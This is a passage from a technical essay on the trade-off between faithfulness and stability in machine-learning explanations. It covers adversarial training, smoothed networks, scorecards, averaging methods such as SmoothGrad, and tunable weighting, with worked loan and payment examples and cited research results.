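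On handwritten digits, adversarial training cut the maximum sensitivity of gradient explanations from 2.32 to 0.21 and their infidelity from 2.42 to 0.36. Infidelity may have fallen partly simply because the model's output changed less, which tends to make errors in predicting it smaller. More recent work, such as *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), combines adversarial training with smoothing inside the network.

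Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues trained image classifiers with rounded units from the start in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025). On one set of photographs, the graininess of the plain gradient picture fell by about half, from 0.39 to 0.20 on their scale. They stopped training each network once it reached a set accuracy, so the comparison can't show whether a fully trained smooth network would be less accurate than a standard one. They also measured graininess within one picture, which is related to stability but doesn't test how the explanation changes after an edit.

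Customers with black-box access cannot retrain a supplier's model, but they can ask the supplier for one trained on noisy records. They can also switch to a larger model, though Zhang and colleagues estimate that this requires much more computation.

For decisions based on a few fields, the company may not need a separate explanation method if it uses a scorecard. The points show each factor's exact contribution to the score, and correcting one factor does not change the points for another. According to *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues, 2024), an explanation can be as faithful, stable and simple as possible at once only if the model is linear, meaning each factor has a constant effect.

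Even a scorecard can have near ties between reasons, and a small correction can move an applicant into a new income band. The main question is whether the simpler model makes worse decisions, which a bank can check by comparing the two models on past applicants. The bank can then decide whether having reasons it can read directly from the model justifies any extra defaults or wrongful refusals.

### Showing ties and keeping the old reason

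A screen that highlights only one word singles it out even when the evidence doesn't support choosing one. If the screen highlighted every word whose score was within 0.04 of the highest, it would show both "urgent" and "new" before and after the clerk's correction. With the noise assumed earlier for near ties, small edits would rarely reverse a lead of more than 0.04.

The set can still change, because a word almost exactly 0.04 behind the leader will enter and leave it with trivial edits. This does less harm than replacing the only highlighted word, since the clerk sees one reason added or removed while the others stay. A record with ten nearly equal words would produce a set too large to be useful, but the clerk would at least see that no single word explains the flag. Gan and colleagues' method makes a finer distinction by marking each feature as clearly important, clearly unimportant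 or undecided.

Storing the reason at the time of the decision, along with everything needed to rerun it, lets an auditor reconstruct the case. But it doesn't make the explanation method more stable. If the record is later corrected, explaining it again may still give a new reason, which the company should store next to the old one.

### What averaging does to a model that switches

Averaging explanations over noisy copies of the input is the remedy whose effect on faithfulness is most disputed. For example, suppose a model returns field B when field A is above zero and field C otherwise, with B and C both at 0.8 and A at 0.01. A will be below zero in about half of the noisy copies. Leave-one-out gives B a score of 0.8 in the copies where A is above zero and C a score of 0.8 in the rest, so the average credits each with about 0.4. The average is almost the same when A is −0.01.

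The averaged explanation is very stable but wrong on both sides of the switch. When A is 0.01, removing B lowers the output by 0.8 and removing C doesn't change it. If the tester removes one field at a time, the original explanation has an infidelity of zero and the averaged one has an infidelity of (0² + 0.4² + 0.4²) ÷ 3, or about 0.11.

If the company isn't sure whether A is really above zero, perhaps because of measurement error, the averaged scores show how much B and C matter on average across the possible values of A, but not what drove this output.

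Yeh and colleagues constructed an example in which averaging the gradient helps. Their model has two inputs, a and b, but depends on only one at a time, and it switches between them repeatedly as the difference between them changes. When a is 20 and b is 11.9, the output is 16. The gradient attributes the output entirely to a, so it predicts that raising b will change nothing. Yet raising b by 4 raises the output to 18, because the model passes through several switches. Averaging the gradient over a wide area gives each input a weight of 0.5 and correctly predicts the rise of 2.

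The averaged explanation is therefore better for predicting the effect of large changes that cross many switches, and someone planning a pricing policy across thousands of customers may learn more from it. The original explanation is better for predicting the effect of small changes to this particular record, so a vendor who can correct one field needs it.

### When smoothing improves both

Yeh and colleagues also proved that the maximum sensitivity of an averaged explanation is never higher than the average maximum sensitivity of the nearby explanations that go into it. So averaging helps most when the explanation is very unstable in a few places and steady elsewhere.

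The second result concerns faithfulness:

infidelity of averaged explanation ≤ C₂ ÷ (1 − 2√C₁) × average infidelity of nearby explanations

C₁ compares how differently the model responds to removals at nearby inputs with how badly the explanations for those inputs predict its response at the original input. It is small when the model behaves consistently but the explanations vary. C₂ depends on how much the errors of the nearby explanations cancel out. It is at most 1, and is much lower if some explanations overstate an effect that others understate.

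Suppose C₁ is 0.04 and C₂ is 0.3. The multiplier is 0.3 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or 0.5, so the averaged explanation has at most half the infidelity of the nearby explanations. If C₁ rises to 0.16, the multiplier becomes 1.5 and improvement is no longer guaranteed. The theorem allows C₁ to be as high as 0.71, but the formula is only meaningful below 0.25, where the denominator is positive.

In the model that switches between B and C, the leave-one-out scores are already exact for single removals on both sides of the switch. All the variation comes from the model, so C₁ equals 1 and the guarantee doesn't apply. It also doesn't apply in any other case where the explanations of nearby inputs are already correct. The proof therefore supports using averaging to reduce errors in the explanation method, but not to address changes in what the model depends on.

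The experiments fit this reading. Averaging the plain gradient on handwritten digits cut maximum sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. On larger photographs, a version of the same method became about half as sensitive, but its infidelity fell only from 0.25 to 0.24. On small colour photographs, infidelity fell while sensitivity stayed at 1.15. When the researchers averaged over increasingly wide areas around the digits, sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity fell and then rose. Sarpong and Commey conclude from this work that stability and fidelity are "not strictly opposed", which is fair as long as the averaging is modest.

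Lower infidelity did not always help people. Yeh and colleagues trained classifiers that relied on either a picture or its caption, and asked 16 people to tell from the explanations which one a classifier had used. Averaging reduced the gradient's infidelity from 0.55 to 0.38, but people's accuracy rose only from 47% to 50%, no better than guessing. Their accuracy reached 88% with an explanation designed to have the lowest possible infidelity.

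Mehrpanah and colleagues reach a less favourable conclusion about smoothing. They treat an averaged explanation as describing a substitute model, in which smoothing has removed the original's sharp changes. They call the difference between the two models' gradients the explanation gap. They can't observe the substitute directly, so they estimate the gap from the change in graininess. For a standard network, SmoothGrad reduced graininess from 0.390 to 0.286, a gap of 0.104. For the network trained with rounded units, the gap was only 0.005, because there was little left to smooth.

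The two papers differ mostly on what an explanation should be faithful to. Mehrpanah and colleagues define the gap as zero for the plain gradient, so any smoothing that changes its graininess counts as a loss of faithfulness. Yeh and colleagues measure how well an explanation predicts the effect of larger changes to the input, which the plain gradient often does badly. Their tests used images, which remain images after a small change in any direction. Neither paper shows how much averaging reduces the accuracy of explanations for payment requests or loan files.

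### Choosing the balance openly

With ordinary smoothing, the balance between faithfulness and stability depends on a setting, such as the amount of noise, whose effect can be hard to predict. Tadesse and colleagues tested SmoothGrad and LIME on simple mathematical functions. On some functions, changing the setting made the explanations both less faithful and less stable. On another, more smoothing made SmoothGrad less faithful but no more stable by their measure.

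Their alternative is to state the balance as two weights and calculate the explanations that suit it best. For two similar records, a simplified version minimises:

faithfulness weight × squared errors in both explanations + stability weight × squared difference between the explanations

In the switching example, the faithful scores for B are 0.8 on one side and 0 on the other:

| Faithfulness weight | Stability weight | B's score when A = 0.01 | B's score when A = −0.01 |
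|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.36 |

The method lets an auditor see how far the company has moved the scores and what it gained in return, though it doesn't remove the conflict. Tadesse and colleagues cite research in which people audited models better with faithful explanations but reasoned better about "what if" questions with stable ones. A company could therefore weight faithfulness and stability differently in its audit log and its planning tools.

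Their method needs the model's gradients, which black-box access doesn't provide. In their main tests, it treated all inputs as equally similar, so it penalised differences in explanations even between very different cases. A company would want to apply the stability weight only to records that its staff consider equivalent.

### Did the remedy remove an error or hide a fact?

A lower flip rate can't settle this question, but repeating the faithfulness check after the remedy usually can. Suppose a company averages the explanations of two systems over noisy copies, then removes the top factor from the original records to see how much confidence the model loses:

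| System | Flip rate before | Flip rate after | Confidence lost before | Confidence lost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME with too few samples | 16% | 3% | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Model that switches between fields | 17% | 2% | 0.40 | 0.22 |

In the first system, averaging removed random error, and the reasons shown are now factors that affect the model's output more. In the second, the new reasons are steadier but affect the output less, so averaging has hidden the switch. The company should restore the original explanations and show the condition that determines which of the two fields the model uses. If it considers the switch unreasonable, it should change what drives the model's decisions, for example by retraining the model to respond more smoothly, because averaging changes only the explanations people see.

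A near tie needs neither. In the payment example, averaging might only make one of the two words rank first more consistently, and the vendor would still need to know about both.
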